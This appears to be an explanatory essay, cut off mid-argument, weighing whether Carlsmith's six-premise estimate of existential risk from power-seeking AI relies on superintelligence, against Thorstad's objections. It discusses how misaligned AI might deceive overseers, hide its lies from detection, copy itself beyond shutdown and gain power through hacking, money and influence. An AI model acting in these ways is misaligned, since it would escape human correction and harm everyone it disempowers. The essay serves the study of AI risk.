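# Whether multi-premise estimates of existential risk from power-seeking AI depend on superintelligence

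## The six-premise argument and the question about superintelligence

Existential risk from power-seeking AI is the possibility that AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend will gain so much power, such as money, computing resources or influence over people, that humanity permanently loses control of the future. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for expecting this outcome into six premises. He assigned each a probability and multiplied them to get an estimate of about 5 percent by 2070. He used the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction and may include a loss of control that leaves people alive.

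Carlsmith does not assume an intelligence explosion, a period of explosive growth in AI capability driven by AI improving AI. His critics doubt that the argument works without one, or at least without superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad raises this doubt about the fifth premise, in which power-seeking grows from costly incidents into the disempowerment of roughly everyone. AI with more ordinary abilities might do a great deal of harm, but that would fall far short of ending human control. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the intelligence explosion the "foundational premise" of the existential-risk thesis and argues that no empirical support for it has emerged in sixty years.

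### The six premises

The premises concern what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which are roughly AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power. He chose 2070 as the horizon because he and many of his readers could expect to live long enough to see whether the claims came true. Each premise is conditional on the ones before it.

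| | Premise, in plain words | Carlsmith's credence (2021) | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
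| 4 | Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5 | Some of this power-seeking scales up until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability. Carlsmith's credence that AI disempowers humanity by 2070, along the route the premises describe, is 5.4 percent. His 40 percent credence in the fifth premise (the disempowerment premise) is conditional. It applies only in a world where people have already built APS systems, deployed some that seek power in unintended ways, and suffered a trillion dollars in damage, equal to about six Hurricane Katrinas. Anyone disputing the 40 percent has to consider how capable AI has become in that world. The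 first premise sets only a minimum, so the leading systems could be barely past it or far beyond it by the time the damage occurs.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls this a leading formulation of the argument and restates it as six unconditional claims: Possibility, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty, Power-Seeking, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. He argues mostly against Alignment Difficulty and Power-Seeking, and only lists doubts about the others. The probabilities, however, are for the conditional version. Multiplying six unconditional probabilities gives the probability that all six claims are true only if the claims are independent of one another, and these plainly are not. Carlsmith has cut his report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, a volume that Thorstad co-edited.

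Carlsmith calls behaviour misaligned when it is unintended and comes from a problem with the system's objectives. In a March 2022 talk, Carlsmith compared an employee who gives a bad presentation, which is a failure of competence, with one who steals the firm's money in a clever way, which is misalignment. Under the third premise, a system counts as aligned in practice if it never engages in misaligned power-seeking on the inputs it actually encounters, even if it would have done so in circumstances that never arose. Carlsmith's wording of the fifth premise includes "in aggregate", so many systems could satisfy it together even if none were dominant.

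Other writers divide the argument differently. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses five claims, the third of which combines disempowerment and catastrophe. This version still needs a separate argument that AI systems seeking power would gain it, so the dispute over superintelligence does not depend on how Carlsmith divides the premises.

Carlsmith asks readers not to rely heavily on his numbers. When he put low-end and high-end guesses into the premises, the product ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending partly on his mood. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that violate one of the premises, such as those caused by a system that doesn't meet the APS definition. He also worries that people may not properly imagine the earlier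 premises being true when they estimate the later ones, and that using more premises tends to lower the product. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He doubts this helped much, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10 percent. He did not update the six individual credences, so readers can't tell which of them had changed. More recently, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a double-digit probability that AI destroys the entire future of the human species. He made this general estimate as he was joining an AI company, and did not derive it from the six premises.

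### What counts as an APS system

The letters stand for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans on some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world when done at an advanced level. Carlsmith's examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military, or political strategy. Many smaller systems can also qualify if together they more or less fully automate the task.

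Agentic planning means using models of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. A person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it is a clear example. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, also counts, but a thermostat does not. A planner has strategic awareness if its models are broad enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and the real environment. Such a system could predict, about as well as a human could, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game of Go.

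Carlsmith deliberately set this bar low because he thinks power-seeking can become a serious route to disempowerment without superintelligence or "human-level AI" in any of the usual senses. An APS system need not outperform humans in every strategically relevant domain, and he calls this an important difference from Bostrom's concept. Among the more precise thresholds, he prefers the level of automation at which machines perform roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he does not think the threat requires it. He admits that the definition includes some systems that might not be all that threatening, alone or even together, so it is closer to a necessary condition of danger than a sufficient one. Accepting the first premise therefore does not mean accepting that AI capable of disempowering humanity is coming, a claim that depends mostly on the fifth premise.

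An APS system is by definition superhuman at something. The disagreement is therefore about how far AI would have to surpass the best humans, and in how many fields at once, to take over the world.

Carlsmith's report also has a slight mismatch between its opening "backdrop picture" and its premises. In the backdrop, building agents *much* more intelligent than humans is playing with fire, and Carlsmith bases his worry about power on this picture. The premises require less capable systems. He allows in a footnote that the backdrop may need fuller automation of human cognitive abilities than the advanced-capability condition implies. A reader who finds the premises plausible because of the backdrop may be thinking of stronger systems than the premises describe.

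### Takeoff, and the argument Carlsmith departs from

Takeoff is the transition from one level of frontier AI capability to a much higher and riskier one. Carlsmith separates five dramatic versions of it, which other discussions often run together:

- In a fast takeoff, the transition takes very little time.
- In a discontinuous takeoff, it goes much faster than some extrapolation from history would have predicted.
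- A concentrated takeoff leaves one actor or group, possibly a misaligned AI system itself, with far more powerful AI capabilities than anyone else.
- In an intelligence explosion, feedback loops in which AI improves AI produce explosive growth for at least some period.
- Recursive self-improvement is narrower: one particular system improves *itself*, then uses its improved abilities to do so again.

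These five do not have to occur together. A takeoff can be fast and still continue earlier trends, leave several actors with similar capabilities, and involve no AI feedback. Bostrom's "hardware overhang", in which plenty of computing power is already available when the software to exploit it arrives, would be an example of a fast takeoff without feedback. Self-improvement can also begin and then peter out. Carlsmith thinks all five can make an important difference to the risk, but he also thinks serious risk can arise without them, and he does not assume any of them.

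The older argument, which Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made famous, relied on a dramatic takeoff. As Thorstad reconstructs it, it starts from the singularity hypothesis, the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans. Bostrom thought superintelligence would most likely emerge either within minutes, hours or days, or within months or years. On such a timescale, a single project would probably gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to achieve global dominance. Its AI would have *cognitive superpowers*, abilities so far beyond ours that it could set up a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top and enforce its will. Two further premises are that almost any final goal can go together with high intelligence (the orthogonality thesis) and that certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources,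 help with a wide variety of final goals (the instrumental convergence thesis). From these, Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that the AI's aims might well be disastrous for people.

In this older argument, Bostrom and Yudkowsky hardly need to argue separately that the AI would win, because they assume that it gains a lead through a fast takeoff and is intelligent enough to win. Carlsmith assumes neither, so he has to defend at his fifth premise a claim that they could infer from their first.

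### Level and speed

The singularity hypothesis makes a claim about how intelligent AI will become and another about how quickly, and by what process, it will get there. One can believe either without the other. Some of Thorstad's own arithmetic brings this out. Suppose that intelligence is a quantity that can grow a thousandfold. At 2 percent a year that takes almost 350 years. If intelligence doubles every two years it takes twenty. In Bostrom's model, where the growth rate itself keeps climbing and the curve shoots up to infinity in finite time, it takes just under eighteen months. The level at the end is the same in all three cases. (The supposition is a generous one. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that levels of intelligence may admit only of ranking, and in that case "a thousand times more intelligent" means nothing.)

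The feedback process could also run for a long time without looking like an intelligence explosion. Bales and colleagues observe that a gain in AI's intelligence might need years of chancy trial and error before it yields a matching gain in AI's ability to design better AI.

They therefore treat power-seeking and the singularity hypothesis as separate arguments, and present the hypothesis as one reason among others to expect dangerous systems. AI might acquire power through *supercapability*, meaning abilities far above human level in tasks useful for gaining power. It might also do so through *supernumerosity*, since copying software is cheap and a large population of capable systems could cooperate. Or people might hand power over, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. Only supercapability requires abilities far above ours, and even those could develop slowly.

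| | Gradual arrival | Fast arrival, driven by AI improving AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI near the level of the best humans** | Human-level systems multiply and spread through the economy over decades | AI research speeds itself up for a while, then stalls near human level |
| **Vastly superhuman AI** | Research passes human level and keeps going, year after year, until it reaches superintelligence | The Bostrom–Yudkowsky argument |

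Carlsmith does not assume any of the five takeoff variants, so his argument does not rely on the right-hand column. That choice does not rule out either row, and the APS definition explicitly leaves room for the top one. Thorstad's objections to the singularity hypothesis apply most strongly to the bottom right cell. Some also apply to gradual progress: if good ideas get harder to find as a field matures, as he argues, superintelligence will take longer to reach that way too. But it may still arrive, and the claim that it will not come suddenly is much weaker than the claim that it will not come at all.

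### Three senses of dependence

To say that Carlsmith's argument "depends on superintelligence" could mean three different things, and some of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

A forecast that a river will flood a town could depend on an upstream dam failing in three ways. It depends *logically* if the conclusion does not follow without a dam failure. It depends *evidentially* if the town could in principle flood in other ways, but every reason the engineers gave for expecting a flood assumes that the dam fails. It depends *probabilistically* if the engineers showed that heavy rain alone could flood the town, but most of the probability they reported comes from years in which the dam fails.

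Carlsmith's argument does not logically depend on superintelligence. None of its six premises mentions superintelligence or an intelligence explosion, and if all six are true, the catastrophe follows whatever level the AI has reached and however it got there. *Humanity in the Age of AI* charges that the explosion is the foundation of the whole thesis. This fits the tradition that runs from the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper to Bostrom, but it is wrong about Carlsmith if it means that the explosion is a logical premise. This kind of independence is easy to achieve, though, because an author can remove almost any assumption from an argument by asserting its consequence instead. The disempowerment premise holds that power-seeking scales to the loss of human control, but it leaves open what sort of AI brings this about, so superintelligence could still be the only reason the premise is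 true.

Thorstad's complaint is about the evidence for the fifth premise, disempowerment. One can test it by asking whether each reason offered for that premise should sway someone who is certain that AI will stay near the level of the best humans. If none of them should, the argument is still valid, but its fifth premise has no support for that person.

The probabilistic sense takes a line of algebra. Write C for the catastrophe and S for the arrival of superintelligence before it. Then

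P(C) = P(C and S) + P(C and not S),

and the estimate depends on superintelligence to the extent that the first term makes up most of the total. This can be so even when the evidential complaint fails. An author might have perfectly good reasons for thinking that human-level systems could disempower humanity, reasons that justify only a small probability, and owe the bulk of the estimate to superhuman scenarios all the same. Nor is that a flaw in itself. The first term already includes the chance that superintelligence arrives at all, so the dependence hurts only if the author has put that chance too high. Evidential dependence is more serious, because it leaves the second term with nothing behind it.

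The same questions apply to the intelligence explosion as to superintelligence, and the answers may differ. An argument could avoid depending on an intelligence explosion in any sense and still rely on superintelligence for its evidence. Carlsmith's published credences cannot settle the probabilistic question, because the 40 percent he gives the disempowerment premise is a single figure for every kind of AI from the weakest APS system upwards. He remarks that this step is less of a foregone conclusion in slower takeoffs, but he does not break down the 40 percent.

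## Carlsmith's case that the risk needs no intelligence explosion

Carlsmith's worry starts from the difference between an accident and an opponent that resists being stopped. A crashed plane stays where it fell, and nuclear contamination, though it spreads and is hard to clean up, isn't *trying* to spread. An AI system whose plans would go better with more power would try to keep whatever it had gained and to defeat the people cleaning up. Carlsmith accepts that systems with no interest in power could do a lot of harm, but he finds it much harder to see how that harm could reach an existential scale, because the power they already had would limit it and they wouldn't resist when people stepped in.

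Carlsmith's basic argument does not involve a sudden jump in capability. Some writers, including Ben Garfinkel and Richard Ngo, have suggested that the arguments for AI risk shifted over the years. Carlsmith sees some of this, but says the basic thought has stayed fairly constant for him and for others he knows: advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and if their objectives were bad, they might have reasons to disempower people. In *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, the published version of his March 2022 talk, he allowed that the danger grows the more events resemble a single self-improving system racing ahead of everyone, but he thought it was "still very real" for people who don't believe that story.

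### Why he set the capability bar low

Carlsmith wanted a threshold for identifying AI systems whose power-seeking, at least in aggregate, people should take seriously as a possible route to disempowering humanity. The usual labels did not suit him. "Human-level AI" can mean a system that is in some general sense as intelligent as a person, a system that can do whatever a given person can do (without specifying an average person or the best one), or a level of automation at which machines do roughly every task better and more cheaply than people. "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) sometimes refers to an ability to learn tasks and sometimes to an ability to perform them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had proposed "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Disempowering humanity would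 be such a change, but that is the outcome Carlsmith was trying to forecast, so the label doesn't identify which systems might cause it. Superintelligence is too high a threshold because he thinks less capable systems could also pose the danger.

Carlsmith chose a low capability threshold because he has yet to hear of one that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubts that one exists. He asks readers to keep in mind the weaker systems it includes when they assign probabilities.

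How much power a skill gives also depends on the world around it. Hacking ability that would have been formidable in 2021 might achieve little against the defences of 2050. Carlsmith accepts an imprecise bar partly because any fixed list of abilities would give different amounts of power over fifty years. He invites readers who want a sharper definition to supply one, and expects much of what he says to apply to stronger systems too.

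### Losing out to many systems

Carlsmith thinks misaligned AI systems could leave people with no say even if no single system dominated the world. Many systems of similar ability could compete and bargain with one another, with none of them in charge. He compares this to the position of chimpanzees, which are powerless even though no single human being or institution rules the world. Discussions of AI takeover often focus on one system that comes to dominate, which Bostrom calls a unipolar scenario, and Carlsmith thinks this focus is too narrow.

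Carlsmith would consider the human position tenuous, whatever sort of takeoff came before, if basically all of the most capable APS systems sought power in misaligned ways and those systems drove and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth. Nearly all the leading systems could go wrong at once without a remarkable coincidence, because their developers would all face the same technical problem. If one developer fails to solve it, the others may well fail too.

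The second condition could come about through ordinary use. Carlsmith imagines that scientists breed chimpanzees who are considerably more intelligent than humans, keep them in a laboratory, and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, find cures for cancer and devise winning business and military strategies, but they don't care about helping people as such. Then a pandemic breaks out, or an election approaches, and somebody uses them. People who refuse to do so lose their elections and fall behind their competitors. As the chimpanzees' work spreads, they run into more and more situations in which taking power for themselves would pay. People hand over influence piece by piece in this story, each time for a good reason, and the chimpanzees never have to become any smarter than they were at the start. (They start out well above us,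 however, which is a detail that critics can use.)

Whether a bid for power succeeds depends on the system's absolute capability and on the strength of the opposition. Carlsmith cites the engineer Eric Drexler's distinction between "supercapabilities" and "superpowers": a system may be extraordinarily good at something without being able to overpower a world full of other capable actors. By the time APS systems exist, people will probably be much better at detecting and containing bad behaviour by AI than they were in 2021. Some of their tools will be AI systems, including specialised ones and ones that people have managed to align. Other misaligned systems might obstruct the bid or cooperate with it. But far more of the world's machinery may run without people by then, leaving more of it for an AI system to take over.

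Carlsmith also distinguishes "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable", and the systems he considers could fall anywhere between those two levels. He is wary of ruling out strategies that people have failed to foresee, but he also refuses to assume that these systems have every physically possible ability.

### The means of gaining power, and their limits

Carlsmith therefore has to discuss how AI systems could gain power. He lists eleven ways, partly to be concrete and partly to show that going from seeking power to getting it is "non-trivial", even for very capable systems.

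| Means | How it could help a misaligned system | The limit Carlsmith attaches |
|---|---|---|
| Capability enhancement | It could sharpen its abilities or gain new ones. | This takes computing power, data and trial and error, and some of the feedback comes only at the pace of the real world. |
| Secrecy | People cannot resist what they haven't noticed. | Governments, companies and computing centres will probably have monitoring in place, and research and manufacturing need conspicuous facilities. |
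| Hacking | It could reach money, information and machines. | Skill counts only relative to the defences of the time. |
| Computing power | It could run more copies of itself, or run faster. | Demand may be high, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. |
| Money | It could buy what it needs and influence the wealthy. | The amount depends on its starting position, its abilities and the competition. |
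| Automated infrastructure | Factories and vehicles that run without people are easier to control. | Infrastructure that still needs human labour is harder to take over. |
| Human labour | People might work for it because of pay, promises, persuasion or threats. | Its value depends on the role people still have in the economy and on how easily the system can enlist them. |
| Social influence | It could steer politics, law and research in its favour. | He states none. |
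| Technology development | Advanced technology is a clear route to power. | Some research needs laboratories, workers, physical experiments and a lot of time. |
| Coordination | Copies of a system might share information and work together far better than human groups. | He states none. |
| Destructive capacity | It could use force, or the threat of force, to coerce or eliminate people. | People would have advantages too, since the world's infrastructure suits human needs. |

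The most important limit is on capability enhancement. A system could outperform the best individual workers by a wide margin without outperforming the best human organisations equipped with the best technology, including aligned AI. A system that barely qualifies as an APS system would therefore have to improve a great deal to outperform those organisations. Whether it can do so depends on its opportunities to improve, and training a better version of itself could take even more resources than its developers spent on the original.

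Many of the other limits involve time, money and facilities. These would seriously hamper a system that had escaped from a laboratory with nothing, but would matter much less to systems that people had already supplied with laboratories, budgets and staff, as in the chimpanzee story. Carlsmith notes that an AI system's main route to power could be largely peaceful, such as selling goods and services that people want. A misaligned system also might not use every means on the list. Its developers might train away any willingness to harm people directly but still leave it inclined to accumulate power in gentler ways.

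### Why warning shots might not be enough

Carlsmith uses "warning shot" to mean misaligned power-seeking by a comparatively weak system that people notice and correct. He expects some warning shots because weak systems are easier to correct and worse at judging when they will be caught, and because researchers may try to provoke the behaviour in controlled environments. If early systems lie to people, break out of confinement or gain access to resources without permission, he thinks everyone should treat this as important evidence about how well the training methods work. He would like this evidence to come early, when the systems are easier to control and there is more time to learn from it.

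Garfinkel, whom Carlsmith quotes, argued in 2020 that if progress is gradual and the problem is real, people should notice it well before it becomes catastrophic. They would then presumably stop building systems that kept failing in alarming ways, and would have time to work on solutions. This is the strongest argument that the risk depends on a fast takeoff, and Carlsmith gives three reasons to doubt it.

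People can recognise a problem and still fail to solve it, or solve only the part they can see. Suppose developers catch a system lying and train it with penalties for lying. The lies they know about will stop, whether the system has learned not to lie or only not to tell lies they would detect. The training might even give the system more information about which lies they would detect.

Another is that the warnings may stop as systems improve, whether or not anybody has fixed the underlying fault. A more capable system can better predict what people want to see and which attempts at misbehaviour would fail. Its good behaviour could convince people that they had solved the earlier problems, or that those problems had only been due to stupidity. Carlsmith adds in a footnote that the period of open misbehaviour might be very short, or might never occur. Understanding why power is useful may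 take much the same kind of awareness as understanding the consequences of getting caught, so a system could acquire both at nearly the same time. If so, capabilities could improve smoothly for years without producing a smooth series of warnings. How much this matters depends on how much more capable the systems are than their overseers. Carlsmith contrasts catching a child in a lie with catching an adult who is much smarter than you.

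His remaining reason depends little on how intelligent the AI is. Some people will use AI systems despite the warnings because they think the risk is low, or because they want profit, power or a lead over a rival. Carlsmith finds it plausible that at some point people will use existing systems even though basically all reasonably cautious developers know that those systems would seek power in circumstances that could easily arise. Cautious developers would then feel pressure to follow.

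He illustrates this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The highest levels of government began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years later the problem was still getting worse, partly because so many actors were involved and some of them denied the evidence. Carlsmith acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, since harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its source. These differences would make a response more likely. The analogy also doesn't fully support the conclusion, because climate change shows that people can fail for decades to stop a harm they understand, but not that they have lost the ability to stop it.

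After the talk, an audience member suggested that COVID-19 had been a useful warning shot for worse pandemics. Carlsmith was doubtful, saying that people he knew who worked on preventing the next big pandemic had found the response disappointing in many respects. He thought AI could easily get everyone's attention if, for instance, a system escaped from a laboratory and stole cryptocurrency, but he was less confident that the attention would prevent a similar incident on a larger scale. His best guess was that people would be quite aware of the problem and would carry on regardless.

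### Correction, and how it could fail

Carlsmith uses "correction" to mean noticing misaligned power-seeking and preventing it from succeeding. Correction could be as easy as shutting down a system that has tried to open a Bitcoin wallet, but it would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world.

Carlsmith takes correction seriously and thinks it might well be enough. He can imagine a series of worsening incidents in which AI systems steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate large numbers of people, and people contain the damage every time. Each incident could also change the conditions for the next, as companies recalled products, legislatures passed laws, and governments perhaps agreed to bans that would have seemed out of the question before. He points to precedents. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United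 States to cut back on nuclear power, perhaps by more than was wise. Fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than he thinks he would have predicted in 1950. People have refrained from human cloning, mainly for ethical reasons. Gradual improvement in AI gives these feedback loops time to work.

They could fail if capabilities escalate very rapidly, for example because AI does more and more of the work of improving AI. Carlsmith calls the plausibility of this "a very open question". Rapid escalation would leave less time to learn from failures, cause more general upheaval, and make a lead more valuable. A six-month lead matters far more when systems improve tenfold in a year than when they improve by a tenth.

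But correction could also fail slowly if making systems safe puts developers at a disadvantage. Safety may require extra money or some loss of capability, which is sometimes called an alignment tax. Without strong coordination, developers who accept these burdens fall behind those who don't. Anyone using safe AI to defend against unsafe AI also has weaker tools for the same reason. If careful developers refuse to cut corners, the least careful developers may gradually end up with the most powerful systems. Carlsmith does not think this is inevitable. Pharmaceutical companies also gain by being first to market, but their safety standards have not collapsed, possibly because regulation, legal liability and market forces keep minimum standards high enough.

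People could also miss failures after deployment. A misaligned system with sufficiently long-term goals might behave well for years because an open attempt at power was not yet worth the risk. The attempt could become worth the risk if other misaligned systems disrupted society badly enough. One failure could thus set off more, even if no system had become more capable.

If people couldn't correct the systems, or were unwilling to do what that would take, they might try to compromise. Carlsmith gives the example of a system with so many backup copies that destroying them all would require shutting down the internet. People might then tolerate the system, or confine it to a limited domain, and keep a share of the power. He doubts that this arrangement would be stable. A system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power, and its continued presence would give it chances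 to do so.

### The grounds for 40 percent

Carlsmith explains the number itself in only a few sentences. He says a trillion dollars of damage is very far from the disempowerment of humanity and need not lead to it, especially if takeoff is slow. But he also thinks things would be "looking dire" by then. The world might start to respond effectively at that point, but this seems to him far from certain.

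Other disasters whose costs he lists did comparable or greater damage without coming close to ending human control of the world. Chernobyl cost roughly $770 billion. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers put the cost of COVID-19 in the United States alone at about $16 trillion, sixteen times the damage in the fourth premise. The 40 percent estimate would be hard to defend based on the amount of damage alone.

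But Carlsmith expects a good number of warning shots before any really costly failure, so the fourth premise can be true only if people did not respond to them adequately. The 40 percent estimate already assumes this inadequate response, which is probably the best argument for a number that high. Someone who trusts people to heed early warnings should therefore lower the probability of the fourth premise, but cannot then apply the same optimism in full to the fifth.

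Even so, Carlsmith thinks humanity is more likely than not to keep control, since he gives the disempowerment premise 40 percent. His three-premise version is slightly more hopeful. In it he gives a 20 percent chance that misaligned systems that are tempting to deploy lead to existential catastrophe, whereas the matching premises in the longer version multiply to about 25 percent. If the other credences stay the same, the 20 percent figure implies a credence close to a third for the disempowerment premise. The difference is small compared with the swings he reports in his own estimates.

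### What changed after 2021

In the March 2022 talk, Carlsmith partly explained why his total had risen from 5 percent to more than 10. He had become more worried especially about premises two to five, though he had not worked out new figures. The disempowerment premise is among those he raised, but by an unknown amount. If he raised only that premise, it would have to be about 78 percent for the total to reach 10 percent. If he raised all four in the same proportion, it would be about 47 percent.

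The shortened report appeared as the chapter "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. Its conclusion, which Carlsmith quoted when he announced the piece in March 2023, again puts the risk at greater than 10 percent. He thought it more likely than not that powerful AI agents would be feasible within his lifetime. The premises still do not require superintelligence. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* takes its six claims from the chapter, which was then forthcoming. The first requires only "relevantly powerful" systems by 2070, a phrase from the abstract of the 2021 report, and none of the six mentions takeoff. The chapter also keeps the stronger picture behind the premises, comparing AI in its conclusion to a second advanced species, potentially much more powerful than our own.

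Since 2025 Carlsmith has written directly about superintelligence. In *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith (2025) introduced a series of essays about gaining safe access to the benefits of superintelligence. He wrote that if things go wrong, superintelligent agents "would be the dominant actors on the planet" and people would be "sidelined, or dead". The first essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, defines the problem for "full-blown superintelligences".

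Carlsmith may still accept the lower bar. The series is about solutions, which should hold for the strongest systems that people might build, so superintelligence is the natural case to study. A risk estimate should also count the weakest systems that could cause the catastrophe. The series' focus does suggest that superintelligent systems now concern him most, though he has kept at least one idea from the 2021 report. In his Substack summary of a November 2025 essay, he writes that AI systems with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter", which is close to how the report defined alignment in practice.

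His more recent work is mostly about how to respond to the risk. At Anthropic he helps write the constitution for Claude, the company's AI model, and in March 2026 he published an essay on restraining AI development for the sake of safety.

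## Thorstad's case that disempowerment is unsupported without superintelligence

Thorstad published *Against the singularity hypothesis* in the peer-reviewed journal *Philosophical Studies* in May 2024. For most of the paper he argues that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively. His objection to Carlsmith comes near the end, in about two pages on how the case for existential risk changes if he is right.

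Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument would lose two supports. A slow rise in intelligence gives less reason to expect one AI system to get far ahead of everybody else, and a smaller intelligence gap gives less reason to think that a system that wanted to cause an existential catastrophe could do so. Thorstad then turns to Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, and Richard Ngo with Adam Bales, who have tried to make the case without the singularity hypothesis. He commends the effort because he thinks the hypothesis is improbable, but adds that these writers face three hurdles that Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not.

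### The three hurdles

Bostrom acknowledges that if powerful AI emerges slowly, other projects have time to compete with the leader, and people have time to learn about the systems and react. Thorstad concludes that the newer arguments need more support for the claim that AI could form a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. Carlsmith never claims that a singleton will form, and he uses the comparison with chimpanzees to show that people could lose control to many competing systems. The point about reaction time does apply to his argument. He answers it with his doubts about warning shots and correction, so the dispute is over whether that answer is good enough.

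The most important hurdle for the disempowerment premise is ability. Thorstad observes that Carlsmith replaces Bostrom's cognitive superpowers with more mundane ones, such as hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. He writes that showing how these could lead to existential catastrophe will take "much more sustained and detailed argument than has been presently provided". His examples omit capability enhancement and technology development, the two of the eleven means on Carlsmith's list most likely to take a system beyond ordinary abilities. Including them makes the list more threatening, but it also helps Thorstad's case, because a defender of the premise who relies on them is describing AI that becomes strongly superhuman on the way to power.

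Thorstad compares the scale of the predicted catastrophe with nuclear war. Citing Ord, he writes that people increasingly agree that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of existential catastrophe. A writer who shows that rogue AI might cause financial disasters, manipulate people or misfire weapons has therefore not yet shown that it could cause a catastrophe on the required scale.

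The comparison with nuclear war works well against anyone who thinks destructive capacity is enough for an existential catastrophe. A system with roughly human abilities that seized the world's arsenals would have no more explosive power than the governments that own them now, and it would still have to deal with the survivors. The comparison is weaker against Carlsmith, who is worried about agents that keep acting and adapt to whatever the survivors try, which warheads can't do. A system could also disempower people without killing them, by shutting them out of every important decision. Thorstad allows for this when he asks for evidence that AI could destroy humanity *or* permanently curtail its potential. But the difficulty of killing everyone in a nuclear war is weak evidence about how hard it would be to take control from them.

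The remaining hurdle is about priorities. If dangerous AI is far off, safety research on today's systems may not apply to the dangerous ones, just as safety techniques for logic-based expert systems might be useless for deep learning. Later generations would also know more, have more money to spend on the problem and, if all goes well, face fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty. These points affect how much to spend now, but not whether the disempowerment premise is true, since a catastrophe in 2065 would make it just as true as one in 2030. A slow takeoff also doesn't have to be distant, because progress can be gradual and already well under way.

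### The footnote and the blog posts behind it

Thorstad gives an example of the missing argument in a footnote, where he writes that Carlsmith "does not argue extensively" for the claim that these powers would let AI permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He refers readers to the fourth section of "Exaggerating the risks, Part 8: Carlsmith wrap-up", which he posted on his blog, *Reflective Altruism*, on 3 June 2023. The post is part of a series in which he argues that people have exaggerated many risks, beginning with Ord's estimate for climate change. In the journal, his objection about ability takes up one paragraph and this footnote.

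The footnote is fair but incomplete. Carlsmith says little in direct support of his 40 percent, and the closest he comes to a worked example is the story of the laboratory chimpanzees, who start out well above human level. But he argues at length that people might fail to correct misaligned systems, and the footnote omits this argument.

Thorstad also raised a different objection in his 2023 posts on the report. He wrote that almost any agent, including toddlers, toads and superhuman machines, would be better placed to achieve its goals if it had more power. It does not follow that a toddler is disposed to disempower humanity. He thought Carlsmith had mainly defended the nearly trivial claim that power is useful, and had given no argument that AI systems would seek enough of it to disempower everyone. This objection applies at every level of capability, so if it is right, assuming superintelligence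 would not fix Carlsmith's argument, because a superhuman system would still need a reason to take over.

### An argument owed and a premise hidden

Thorstad's published claim is about what writers have shown so far. For each of the three hurdles, he writes that these writers "will need to work harder". He does not claim that the disempowerment premise is false, that only superintelligence could make it true, or that Carlsmith secretly assumes superintelligence. A sufficiently detailed argument from ordinary abilities would meet his request.

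Thorstad's later remarks fit this reading. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, he said he had chosen the singularity hypothesis because the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom had defended it seriously enough to merit an academic reply, although he thought it was already losing popularity. He said some readers responded sympathetically: they found the hypothesis too strong, but thought other arguments were improving and saw reasons to worry about AI that didn't involve an intelligence explosion. He was more critical of people who now defend a "weak" singularity hypothesis without accelerating growth or intelligence far beyond ours, which he called an entirely different claim that needs its own discussion. Because he separates these claims so firmly, he probably doesn't see Carlsmith's argument as a restatement of the singularity hypothesis.

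The stronger charge is that superintelligence is a hidden premise. A critic who thinks an argument is owed will be satisfied when somebody supplies it. A critic who alleges a hidden premise thinks that nobody could supply it without bringing in superintelligence, so that anyone who accepts the disempowerment premise has already assumed it, knowingly or not. Thorstad's materials suggest the following version:

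1. Carlsmith's total of about 5 percent requires a substantial credence in the disempowerment premise.
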